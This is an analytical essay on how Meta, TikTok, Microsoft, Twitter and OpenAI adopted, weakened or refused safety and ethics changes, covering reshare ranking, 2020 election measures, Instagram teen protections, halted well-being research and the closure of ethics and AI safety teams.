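The team's most important success of this kind concerned reshares. Suppose Ana posts an article that Ben might reshare, and Chloe would see his reshare. Facebook estimated how likely Ben was to comment on Ana's post, and how many comments and reshares the post would attract from Chloe and others further down the chain. A high value for the second estimate, called "downstream MSI", moved the post up Ben's feed.

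Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Integrity staff later focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing its role for civic and health posts (politics, public affairs and medicine) reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists an internal post titled "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health".

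Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to approve a wider version. She reported afterwards that he was open to a test but didn't think the company "could go broad". "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. The narrower change stayed in place, but extending it now depended on its effect on MSI, the measure that had helped to create the problem. How much a wider launch would have reduced engagement is unclear from the reporting.

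The restriction to civic and health posts left a large gap because Facebook relied on software, called a classifier, to identify civic posts, and any it missed kept their downstream points. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* reports that the classifier missed many civic posts in countries at risk of violence. The team planned a month-long test that would remove downstream MSI from all posts in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. The test would also try slowing posts that were spreading quickly through reshares and demoting posts at least two reshares from the author. Each method would apply to about 1% of users, with another 1% as a control group. Although these tools were meant for crises, the team planned to measure their effects on MSI and sessions as well as on inflammatory content.

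These methods ignore what a post says. The staff who designed the test considered this an advantage because Facebook would be changing how posts spread rather than judging particular opinions. The company's spokesman, Joe Osborne, gave it as a reason to use reshare demotions sparingly, since they also reduce the spread of harmless posts. Both points are correct. Relying on classifiers misses harmful posts wherever the classifiers are poor, but limiting reshares regardless of content slows a good deal of ordinary conversation.

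The civic and health change lasted, and Facebook later went further in the same direction. In August 2021, it said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits. By then Facebook had faced months of criticism over its role in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and its own surveys suggested that users wanted less politics.

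### The 2020 election measures

Facebook spent months preparing temporary emergency measures for a disputed US election. Staff called them "break glass" measures. The company used 63 in all, including limiting recommendations of political groups, demoting posts that software flagged as likely to incite violence, and slowing unusually fast-spreading links from unfamiliar websites.

One of the best-documented measures followed the November 2020 US election, when employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were going viral. They proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality", an internal score for how trustworthy a publisher's journalism was. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that Zuckerberg agreed. Employees told the reporters that large publishers such as CNN and NPR became more visible and highly partisan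 pages less so.

Outside researchers have tried to measure what the measures achieved as a whole. In a project run jointly with Meta, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, analysed about a billion posts that US adults had reshared between July 2020 and the end of January 2021. They counted a post as misinformation if Facebook's outside fact-checkers had rated it, or closely matching content, false. Then they compared periods in which Facebook had many emergency measures running with periods in which it had few. Among posts with at least 100 reshares, the average number of reshares was:

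| Period | Emergency measures | Misinformation | Political posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to 8 October | Few | 770 | 735 | 951 |
| 9 October to 10 December | Many | 495 | 674 | 928 |
| 11 to 31 December | Few | 572 | 583 | 885 |
| January | Many | 534 | 645 | 798 |

The spread of widely shared misinformation fell by 36% once the measures began, while the spread of political posts fell by 8% and that of posts in general by 2%. When Facebook withdrew many of the measures in December, the spread of misinformation rose by 16%, while the other two kept falling. This is roughly what one would expect if the measures worked.

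It is not proof, because Facebook didn't assign the measures at random. The number of widely shared misinformation posts also fell by about 90% between 1 July and 1 December, and part of that fall came before the main measures began. González-Bailón and colleagues suspect that Facebook made other changes it has not disclosed. They asked Meta for more details of its interventions but did not receive them. They also mention an earlier study that found minimal effects from a measure to raise the visibility of credible sources, a finding that is hard to reconcile with what the employees told The New York Times.

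Even a real fall in misinformation may not have changed many minds. A newer study from the collaboration with Meta found that removing untrustworthy sources from people's feeds during the 2020 election did not measurably shift their beliefs, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The commentary warns that technology companies may use this result to excuse themselves. Studying repeat offenders rather than individual posts can also miss most of the false posts in circulation. González-Bailón and colleagues found that ordinary users started 89% of the reshare chains rated false, and that only about one false chain in seven also met their definition of an untrustworthy source.

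The measures restricted ordinary speech. In a memo to staff, the company compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. It gave the example of limits on live videos that software had flagged as possibly related to the election, which also affected some unrelated videos. The effect on engagement is less certain, and employees who liked the calmer feed did not know how keeping it would affect the time users spent on the platform.

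Some of those employees asked at a staff meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, told reporters, "There has never been a plan to make these permanent." Facebook later withdrew at least 34 of the measures, many in early December, and brought some back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. It kept a few permanently, including its refusal to recommend political groups.

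Rochefort and Rogoff, of the campaign group Ranking Digital Rights, argue that Facebook dropped the measures because they harmed "virality and growth". Investigators for the congressional committee on the January 6th attack looked for evidence of this motive and found little. In Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, they report that people who wanted bold action at Facebook and Twitter met resistance more often for political reasons than for explicitly financial ones. Their account deserves more weight because they had access to internal records and interviews. But the shortage of direct evidence does not rule out a growth motive, since managers who had spent years being judged on engagement would not necessarily mention it each time they objected.

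Even the permanent ban on recommending political groups did not work as promised. In January 2021, reporters found that Facebook was still recommending some, including groups whose members had advocated storming the Capitol. Facebook updated its list of political groups continuously, but its recommendation systems used stored copies that could be one or two days old, according to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021).

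### Which conditions recur

Zuckerberg's support is the most obvious common factor. He backed the video cut, MSI and the boost for trustworthy publishers, and he stopped the wider version of the downstream change. A large change to News Feed seems very unlikely to have shipped without his approval. Less senior staff could apparently approve a small one, as the discussion with the communications department about the angry emoji suggests. His support didn't guarantee that a change would last. He promoted Facebook's fact-checking programme for years, then ended it in the United States in January 2025. Indicator's *An 18-month study found that fact-checking on Facebook reduced engagement* links the programme's end to a resurgence of the viral hoaxes it was meant to counter.

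Public crises only partly explain why these changes shipped. Facebook cut viral video after a year of criticism over Russian interference, changed the ranking of health posts early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and adopted its emergency measures around a disputed election. But Facebook was in a crisis for most of this period, and it rejected many proposals in the same months. Zuckerberg declined to extend the downstream change the same spring Facebook adopted it for civic and health posts. A crisis can get a proposal in front of the chief executive and may encourage him to approve something temporary, as with the election measures.

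Effects on engagement strongly influenced some decisions. In 2020, a Facebook team trained software to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted them. The first version reduced objectionable content but also sessions, so the team built a second that demoted more posts, each less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in view but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and the company approved it. According to Bloomberg, integrity staff generally had to explain how a proposal would affect growth and engagement. Osborne told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. That may be true, but the team weakened this change because the first version reduced sessions.

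The video cut is the clearest exception. It reduced time spent on Facebook by about 17 times the percentage that Daisy did on Instagram. Managers can find a large loss easier to approve than a small one if they expect to recover it, which probably explains the difference. Zuckerberg told investors that people would interact more with each other over time, and his staff believed that passive video was driving down comments and original posts. Daisy's supporters could offer no comparable way to recover the lost ad clicks.

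Facebook limited the downstream change to two subjects and a few countries, which helps explain why it shipped. Narrow scope does not explain why MSI or the video cut shipped, since both affected almost everyone. Integrity staff generally had to propose narrow changes, whereas the chief executive and the News Feed team could remake the whole feed, so it is hard to separate the effect of scope from that of who proposed the change.

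Ownership seems to matter more for whether a change lasts. MSI belonged to the News Feed team, which spent years adjusting it and had its own reasons to maintain it. The election measures depended heavily on Civic Integrity, which Facebook broke up in December 2020 while it was withdrawing the measures. The downstream change is an exception, since it survived although integrity staff proposed it. Once Facebook had taken those points out of the formula for civic and health posts, keeping them out took relatively little work. The ban on recommending political groups needed an up-to-date list in every recommendation system every day, and it was failing within months.

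## Safety changes that were refused, delayed or weakened

Meta's managers could stop a safety change without formally rejecting it by delaying it for more study, shipping it as an option few people would find, or ending the research behind it. The best-documented examples concern teenagers on Instagram. Most come from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*, the school districts' brief that also quotes the messages about Project Daisy.

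### What the documents can prove

The districts' brief over-represents conflict, because a proposal that every team accepted is of little use in a lawsuit. Readers can learn from it how Meta turned down a particular proposal, but not how often Meta does so. Short quotations can also be misleading. According to the brief, Instagram's leadership told researchers in 2020 to "give us a story that frames our decision that we've already made". The lawyers don't name the writer, so the words might be a manager's instruction or a researcher's bitter summary of one.

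Meta makes much the same complaint in *Beyond the Headlines* (January 2026), which accuses the lawyers of using "cherry-picked quotes and snippets of conversations taken out of context". The complaint is fair for chat messages but less persuasive for growth forecasts and launch recommendations, because managers had those documents when they made their decisions.

Sworn testimony is better evidence than a lawyer's summary, since witnesses who lie risk perjury charges and both sides can question them. Some of the testimony below comes from depositions quoted in the brief, and some from an August 2026 trial in a parallel case that 29 states brought against Meta.

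Court findings are much scarcer. Before that trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to decide the case in Meta's favour on the documents alone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes "numerous disputes of fact", meaning that a jury could reasonably believe either side. The judge found, and Meta didn't dispute, that Meta had not followed the notice and parental-consent rules of a federal children's privacy law, but she left open whether the law applied to the company. Neither ruling is a finding that Meta put growth ahead of safety.

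### Private accounts: five years of delay

Only approved followers can see the posts of a private Instagram account. In autumn 2019, Instagram's researchers interviewed users in Los Angeles about unwanted contact. Almost all the interviewees thought that younger users and new users should start with private accounts. The lead researcher recommended that all teenagers start with them. Strangers could still tag, mention and message people with private accounts, so the researcher also proposed allowing tags, mentions and group messages only from people the teenager was connected to.

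Meta asked its growth team how making teenagers' accounts private by default would affect use. One member replied, "This will likely smash engagement." By spring 2020, the team had estimated that the change would lose Meta 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. That March, researchers set out two options: make new teenagers' accounts private by default, or invite teenagers to choose privacy. They noted that the invitation carried "less risk to engagement metrics". In April, managers decided not to change the default.

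Two researchers then wrote an internal note supporting the decision, arguing that limiting contact from strangers would remove an important way for new users to form good connections. This argument has some merit, since a teenager with an unusual interest may have nobody nearby who shares it. But the brief also quotes researchers saying privately that Meta should "man up and default people", so the note is poor evidence of what the two believed.

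Meta also estimated that private defaults would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. If both estimates were right, Meta would have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions for each monthly user it lost (5.4 million × 365 ÷ 1.5 million). The districts' lawyers say that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. The true number could be far lower, though still very large. The lawyers' total assumes the default would have covered every teenager from the first day, although one option under discussion applied only to new accounts. They also don't limit the figure to interactions with adults when they first cite it.

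The proposal came back in August 2020. Meta's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team objected, forecasting that after five years 2.2% fewer teenagers would use the product each day. Some of its members also doubted the motive for the change, and one wrote that it "was never really about increasing safety". Meta did not launch it, and the reason is clearer than it was for Daisy. According to later internal documents, "the growth impact was too high" and Meta had dropped the idea over "growth concerns".

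Meta made part of this change in 2021. It stopped adults from starting private chats with teenagers they weren't connected to, and it introduced private accounts for new users under 16 in the United States and under 18 in some other countries. Younger teenagers who already had accounts got a notification encouraging them to switch. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's head of safety and well-being from 2020 to 2023, testified that even new users only saw a sign-up screen with the private option already selected, which was not a true default. Jayakumar said Meta knew this would produce fewer private accounts and chose it because of growth.

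One employee complained that the change had a "terrible impact on teen engagement and retention" and no detectable effect on measures of harm. This complicates the districts' case as well as Meta's, since it suggests that the benefit was smaller than the researchers had predicted. But this version left out most existing accounts and couldn't have protected the 30% to 40% of teenagers who had registered as adults. In February 2022, staff also found that adults were still sending half of the message requests teenagers received, partly because the limit on messages didn't cover senders whose age Instagram didn't know.

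Meta began making all teenagers' accounts private in September 2024 as part of a package called Teen Accounts. By then, anyone who was 13 during the Los Angeles interviews was about 18. Five US senators later asked Mark Zuckerberg which teams were involved in the delay, according to Senator Brian Schatz's *Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*.

Meta now cites private accounts as proof that it makes decisions that "could hurt engagement and growth". It deserves credit for going ahead with them despite forecasting a substantial loss. It also reports, without giving figures, that teenagers in the new accounts had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight. Its broader claim to have "consistently put teen safety ahead of growth for over a decade" is hard to reconcile with its decision in August 2020 to follow the growth team's advice over that of five other teams.

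### Vetoes: cosmetic-surgery filters and staff

In October 2019, Meta temporarily banned Instagram filters that mimic plastic surgery. It then consulted 18 outside experts, and a large majority recommended prohibiting the filters because of known effects on body image and mental health. Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020. People could again make and share the filters, but Instagram would not promote them in its gallery.

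The districts' lawyers cite no numerical forecast of what the company would have lost from a ban. An internal document listed "competitiveness/growth" as a key consideration, on the grounds that any restriction would probably reduce engagement if people went elsewhere. The same argument could be made against almost any protection that a competitor hadn't adopted.

Several senior people opposed lifting the ban. One executive, whose daughter had been in hospital twice partly because of body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance), told Zuckerberg it was not "the right call given the risks". Another warned that critics would "rightly" accuse Meta of putting growth ahead of responsibility. These objections carry more weight than anonymous complaints in a chat because these people were close to the decision.

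Meta's review of published research linked altered selfies to body dissatisfaction and eating disorders, but the evidence was not conclusive, because people who already dislike their faces may use more filters. This uncertainty could justify leaving the filters available to adults, but it is a weaker reason to leave them available to teenage girls, who were among the heaviest users and whom the experts considered especially vulnerable.

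Adam Mosseri rejected a related project, according to a former employee's deposition. The team had built software to identify posts likely to make people feel worse about their looks, so that Instagram could stop recommending them to teenagers at risk. For a tenth of teenagers, such posts made up 57% of the recommendations in Explore, the section where Instagram suggests posts from unfamiliar accounts.

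Managers can also block many changes by refusing to pay for the staff who would build them. In August 2021, Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked Zuckerberg to invest more in well-being work, which Clegg described as "both under-staffed and fragmented across teams". Clegg sent a smaller request that November. According to the brief, Zuckerberg answered neither message and the extra staff never came. Clegg and Zuckerberg may have discussed the requests elsewhere, so the lack of new staff is stronger evidence of a refusal than the lack of replies.

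Earlier requests had received similar answers. In 2017, Kevin Systrom, who then ran Instagram, asked for more engineers to work on safety. Zuckerberg replied that he probably couldn't provide 13 in the near term because Facebook had "more extreme issues". That October, Instagram's safety team had 22 engineers for more than 850 million monthly users, or one for roughly every 39 million. In 2019, an executive requested 24 people for well-being work across the company, and Mosseri replied that he didn't expect Instagram to fund them any time soon. Nobody seems to have weighed any of these requests against a growth forecast. Granting them would have left fewer engineers for other work, and Zuckerberg's 2017 answer was a reasonable way to ration engineers during a crisis, but it is harder to defend as a policy over four years, given how quickly Meta was growing.

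### Options that few people choose

Until 2021, Meta's main answer to excessive use was a display of how much time people had spent on its apps. By March 2020, employees knew that the display was miscounting and discussed removing it, but Meta kept it, partly for fear of losing credibility with its mental-health partners.

In December 2021, Instagram launched Take a Break, which reminded users to pause after a set period. Its designers wanted to test a version that was on by default for new teenagers. Managers refused to allow the test. They called the default a "one-way door" because switching off a safety feature after launch "looks really bad". The worry is understandable, but without a test Meta never measured how much the default would have reduced engagement or how much it would have helped. The team also planned to "disregard" any version that materially damaged growth, engagement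 or revenue. The optional version easily met this requirement because Meta predicted that fewer than 1% of teenagers would use it.

Mosseri announced the feature the day before he testified to Congress, writing that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. He did not mention how few had set them. At one point 1.8% of teenagers used the feature, according to an internal document shown at the 2026 trial and reported in Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). The districts' brief gives a lower adoption rate of 0.45%, perhaps for a different date or group.

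Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed the low figure. He testified that the reminders "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that the early figures no longer mattered once Meta turned the feature on for all teen accounts in late 2024. A lawyer for the states pointed out that the states had already sued Meta by then.

George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on safety features at Instagram, told the court that leadership did not approve turning on Quiet Mode, a 2023 feature that silences notifications, by default for younger teenagers. He said that turning such features on by default would have had a "notable negative impact" on engagement. According to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, 8.7% of users adopted Quiet Mode. The same report says Francesco Fogu, a design director at Instagram, testified that he did not know the adoption figures but conceded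 that Meta expected lower use if people had to turn the tools on themselves.

TikTok judged some of its screen-time tools by similar measures. When it tested weekly screen-time updates for minors, staff reported "neutral" effects, with no change in daily users, retention or time spent in the app. Another internal report, on promoting screen-time tools to minors, listed time in the app as a guardrail, a measure that new features are not supposed to worsen. A tool meant to reduce time on TikTok has probably failed at its main purpose if it passes that test, though it might still help by shifting some use away from bedtime.

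The evidence on TikTok is weaker because the districts' lawyers selected both reports and parts of the lawyers' account are redacted. Still, TikTok had reason to expect little from tools that depend on self-control. An internal company document described minors as lacking the "executive function to control their screen time", according to a World Happiness Report (2026) chapter that strongly criticises social media companies.

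### Project Mercury and the end of a study

In late 2019, Meta's researchers designed an experiment called Project Mercury to find out whether the company's apps were affecting people's well-being. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as normal. They would work with the survey company Nielsen and combine questionnaires with records from the apps and participants' phones. Such an experiment can show whether Facebook makes people lonely or lonely people use Facebook more, which an ordinary survey can't. The researchers considered their design much better than those of earlier outside studies.

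In a pilot study, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project, arguing internally that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased the answers. Clegg asked whether that could explain the whole effect. One researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another employee worried that hiding bad results would make Meta look like a tobacco company (The Jakarta Post, *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram*, 2025).

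Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, later gave a fuller defence in posts quoted by Legal Reader. He said the pilot was meant to test whether the design could overcome "expectation effects", and that it couldn't. In another post, which Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta*, he said the people who felt better after leaving were those who already thought Facebook was bad for them.

This objection is serious because people can't quit Facebook without knowing it, whereas researchers in a drug trial can give some patients a dummy pill. Someone who has read for years that Facebook causes depression may report feeling better after a week away because they expected to, and random assignment doesn't prevent this.

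But the objection shows only that the pilot couldn't separate expectation from a real effect. The pattern Stone described would also appear if Facebook harmed some people and they had noticed, since they would both believe it was bad for them and feel better without it. The problem was a poor reason to abandon the question, because researchers could have tried to separate the two explanations in an improved study by telling participants different things before the break, or by relying more on outcomes such as sleep that a phone can help to record.

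Meta also took part in a larger study with the same weakness. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised experiments before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks reported an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations on an index of their emotional state, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Reason (2025) reports that eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta and that the samples included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Its article concludes that the study found little evidence of harm.

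The larger study makes the direction of Mercury's result more credible but suggests that the average effect is small. A minority of users could still be substantially harmed. The districts' account of Mercury does not give the number of participants or the size of the effect, and the finding it quotes is about Facebook users generally, so the pilot is weak evidence about teenagers on Instagram. The joint study also counts against the idea that Meta suppressed all unfavourable research, because Meta employees helped to publish it.

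Meta answers the wider charge by citing a National Academies report that found no effect of social media on adolescent mental health across the whole population. Meta also says that the share of US teenagers with major depression fell from 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, while their use of social media held steady or rose. These are good reasons to doubt that social media alone drives national trends. They have little bearing on the case for private accounts or filters, because a sexual message from a stranger is harmful whatever the national depression rate.

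Meta continued to study well-being after Mercury. It surveyed more than 1,000 mental-health clinicians in 2022 and began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year in 2023. But it gave up an in-house experiment that could show cause and effect, the kind of evidence Daisy's supporters had needed at their launch review.

Cayce Savage, a former Meta researcher, describes a similar problem in the company's virtual-reality business. In written answers to the US Senate (*Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, 2025), Savage rejected Meta's denial that it had curtailed research on child safety. A Meta spokeswoman had said that the allegation combined a few examples into a false narrative and that Meta had no "blanket prohibition" on research about children under 13. Meta could have stopped particular studies without a blanket prohibition, so the denial doesn't settle whether it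 did.

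## What limits an ethics team's authority, and how teams are closed or moved

The five Meta teams that recommended private accounts for teenagers in August 2020 could not require anyone to ship the change. Interviews with ethics staff elsewhere suggest that many are in an even weaker position, because no rule requires product teams to talk to them.

### What ethics staff told researchers

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who work on AI ethics, including employees, academics and consultants. Many were current or former members of responsible AI teams. The researchers also observed industry workshops and training programmes.

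They found that companies' policies, practices and results were decoupled. A company may promise to test its models for unfairness and then not run the tests. Or it may run every test without making the product fairer, because the results arrive too late or nobody has to act on them. An outsider can discover missing tests fairly easily, but tests that change nothing are harder to spot because the company can truthfully report that it ran them.

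Ali and colleagues call the staff "ethics entrepreneurs", meaning people who try to establish a new practice without the authority to order it. They have to persuade engineers and product managers one by one. The study identifies three barriers: companies organise their work around product launches, ethics is hard to measure in a business that relies on metrics, and frequent reorganisations break up the relationships that staff depend on.

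Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and all but two led teams or held senior posts. The researchers call them "ethics owners" because in corporate language, to "own" a project is to coordinate it across the company without doing all the work. Even these people struggled to say how their organisation defined ethics or which executive should be responsible for it. One described an internal negotiation over whether to accept a client as "more about the mechanics and politics" than about ethics.

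Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners mostly worked on things their company wasn't yet doing but could do without changing much else. That leaves room for a new workshop or review, but not for a proposal to stop judging product teams by clicks. Nearly all the interviewees also said that outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed, which suggests that the jobs become less secure when the pressure eases.

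Ali's interviewees consistently said that regulation would make leaders take their work seriously, especially if it carried fines. One of Metcalf's interviewees said that the absence of regulation made "doing ethics" easier to organise. Both views make sense, because someone who works without legal requirements has more freedom to decide what to examine but fewer grounds for insisting when a product manager refuses to cooperate.

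Both studies are small and rely mainly on people who do ethics work or care strongly about it. A product manager might remember the same meetings differently, with a colleague raising a vague objection late. The studies are therefore better evidence of how the obstacles work than of how common they are.

### How a concern gets lost

Suppose a company is building software to rank job applicants. Dana, who works on the company's responsible AI team, would want to know whether it ranks women lower than equally qualified men. If the company doesn't require a review, she first has to find out that the software exists, perhaps from a friend on the product team or from the launch announcement.

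If the product manager does consult Dana, it may be only three weeks before the launch, since Ali and colleagues found that reviews often came late. Dana would need past applications labelled by sex, which the company may not have. Ali and colleagues' interviewees often had to find the time and money to build such datasets themselves. If the work takes eight weeks, Dana will appear to be delaying the launch by five weeks, although most of that delay comes from consulting her so late.

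The manager also has a target to meet that quarter. One interviewee said that however much people want to do a good job, "quarterly goals will get in the way". According to Ali and colleagues, a recommendation that might hurt engagement or a model's performance needed "irrefutable quantitative evidence", but the companies' data systems weren't designed to measure fairness. Instagram's researchers had a large experiment to support Project Daisy, but Dana may have only a plausible worry and a few examples.

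Even if she gets her eight weeks and fixes the problem, she will have little to show for it, because the result is a complaint or lawsuit that never happens. To use invented numbers, suppose each review costs the company $1 million in delay and removes a 5% chance of a $40 million scandal. The expected saving is $2 million, twice the cost. After ten reviews the company has spent $10 million, but if it had skipped them all, it would still have had about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of avoiding every scandal. So a competitor that did no reviews would probably look just as safe and have $10 million more.

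But if the chance of scandal were 1%, the same review would cost more than it saved, at least for the company, and managers would have trouble telling from experience alone which case they faced. They have some reason to be sceptical of a team that can always claim to have prevented something.

A reorganisation can then remove much of Dana's influence, because it depended on what one person remembered and trusted her to do. She may have spent two years getting to know a manager who now calls her at the start of a project. When that manager moves, the replacement has no reason to call and may not know why the product includes a particular check. Growth staff lose colleagues in reorganisations too, but a new manager can see on a dashboard what they contributed last quarter.

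### The tactics staff use

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed presented ethical problems as problems of product quality. This works well when the two overlap, as when speech recognition fails for people with certain accents. An engineer can fix that as a product flaw without accepting any argument about justice. The approach works badly when a product harms people while doing what its designers intended. A team that has always justified its work by its commercial value will also find it harder to defend a change that costs money.

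Ethics staff also look for allies in product teams and try to join projects early, when changes are still easy to make. Early involvement is probably the most useful of these tactics because it addresses late reviews directly. But one person can attend only so many planning meetings, and the product teams that welcome ethics staff may not be the ones that most need help. Staff who depend on invitations also have a reason to soften their criticism.

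A standard checklist or automated test can reach far more products. Some interviewees tried to persuade product teams to adopt automated ethics tools because the tools caused less friction than a meeting. But a team may treat the items on the list as the whole job. Ali and colleagues similarly warn that universal numerical thresholds for fairness in regulation may not suit every product and could create new harms.

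Outside pressure can sway executives when their colleagues can't. Staff can cite a critical news story or bring in outside researchers. One of Metcalf's interviewees, who worked at a social media platform, spent much of his time listening to such researchers because he thought product teams overestimated their own understanding. But an employee who encourages outside criticism risks being seen as disloyal. One of Ali's interviewees said that being "very loud about putting more brakes on" AI development was risky, and Ali and colleagues found the risk especially serious for staff from marginalised backgrounds.

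Even a well-connected employee may not get a hearing. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI agreement with the Pentagon. He had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, sought support from prominent outside researchers and proposed a framework, which he says was never evaluated. Google signed the agreement. Turner seems to have tried most of what an employee without formal authority can try, though this is one participant's account and concerns a contract rather than a product.

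### Closures from 2020 to 2023

Companies can also take away whatever authority a team has by closing it. "Closure" can mean that the company dismisses the staff, spreads them among other teams, or keeps the team together under a new manager. Only dismissal clearly ends the work, and it is less common than you would think from the headlines.

Facebook broke up its Civic Integrity team of roughly 300 people in December 2020. The company said it was moving the staff into a larger integrity organisation so that more of Facebook could use what they had learned about elections. Frances Haugen, who had worked on the team, later told 60 Minutes that managers had treated the election as safely over. Both accounts could be accurate. Many of the staff kept working on integrity, but they no longer belonged to a group whose first responsibility was Facebook's effect on politics. A month later, a crowd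 attacked the US Capitol. Nobody can know whether keeping the team intact would have changed Facebook's part in the attack. Facebook had always described its election measures as temporary, so it might have withdrawn them even if the team had stayed together.

Meta gave a similar explanation in September 2022 when it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had around two dozen staff. It said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company, but didn't guarantee them new jobs. Meta lost a group that could compare the risks of products built by different teams, but it didn't lose a formal check on launches, because the team had only been able to advise.

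Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff the following week, saying that the company was losing more than $4 million a day. The cuts removed all but one member of its machine-learning ethics team. In 2021, that team had studied the software that chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. It found that the software favoured white people's faces over Black people's, and women's over men's, by fairly small margins. Twitter then largely stopped cropping photographs automatically. Without the team, Twitter could keep that change but could not do more studies of the same kind.

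Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. According to a March 2023 report by Platformer, the company cut it to about seven in a reorganisation in October 2022 and eliminated the rest the following March, during layoffs of 10,000 people. An executive had told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Publicly, Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI.

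The Office of Responsible AI survived, so Microsoft still had a central group writing its rules, but it had closed Ethics and Society, the team that helped product designers apply them. A former employee told Platformer that people would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." If that was common, closing the team made Microsoft's policy harder to apply to its products. Staff inside the product teams may have taken over that work, but outsiders have no good way to check how many of them there were or what they did.

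### OpenAI's successive safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work more often than any other company discussed here. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work more deeply into its research.

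One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said on leaving that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which researchers who train large models need much as an Instagram safety team needs engineers. Without it, a team can be unable to run its experiments even if it has an important title and is backed by a public promise.

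That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune (2024) that roughly 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do most of what people can do, and that only about 16 remained. He attributed the departures to people "sort of individually giving up". Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and the count depends on whose work qualifies as AGI safety. But if he was roughly right, OpenAI couldn't have integrated all of Superalignment's expertise into other teams, because many of the experts had left.

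OpenAI next redistributed the staff of its AGI Readiness team, whose leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. The team's economic research went to the company's new chief economist, but Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). One policy researcher who had worked closely with him left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that she could pursue safe AGI more effectively outside the company. A company that redistributes a team risks losing its staff, and an organisation chart won't show that risk.

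In September 2024, OpenAI set up a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. By early 2026 it had disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left the company in July 2026.

In the same week of July, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. The company had just merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, previously a vice president of research and head of alignment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

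Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the merger in a memo that Zeff obtained for Wired. He wrote that the company was training models much faster and releasing them at much shorter intervals, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen added in a statement that safety staff should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

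His argument answers one of the main complaints in the interview studies. A safety researcher who helps plan a model's training can raise a problem months before anyone sets a launch date. OpenAI also gave responsibility for safety to Glaese, who had run alignment research. But the memo treated the faster releases as a given that safety staff had to adapt to. Slower releases would also have reduced the coordination problem, but nothing in Chen's published remarks suggests that OpenAI considered them.

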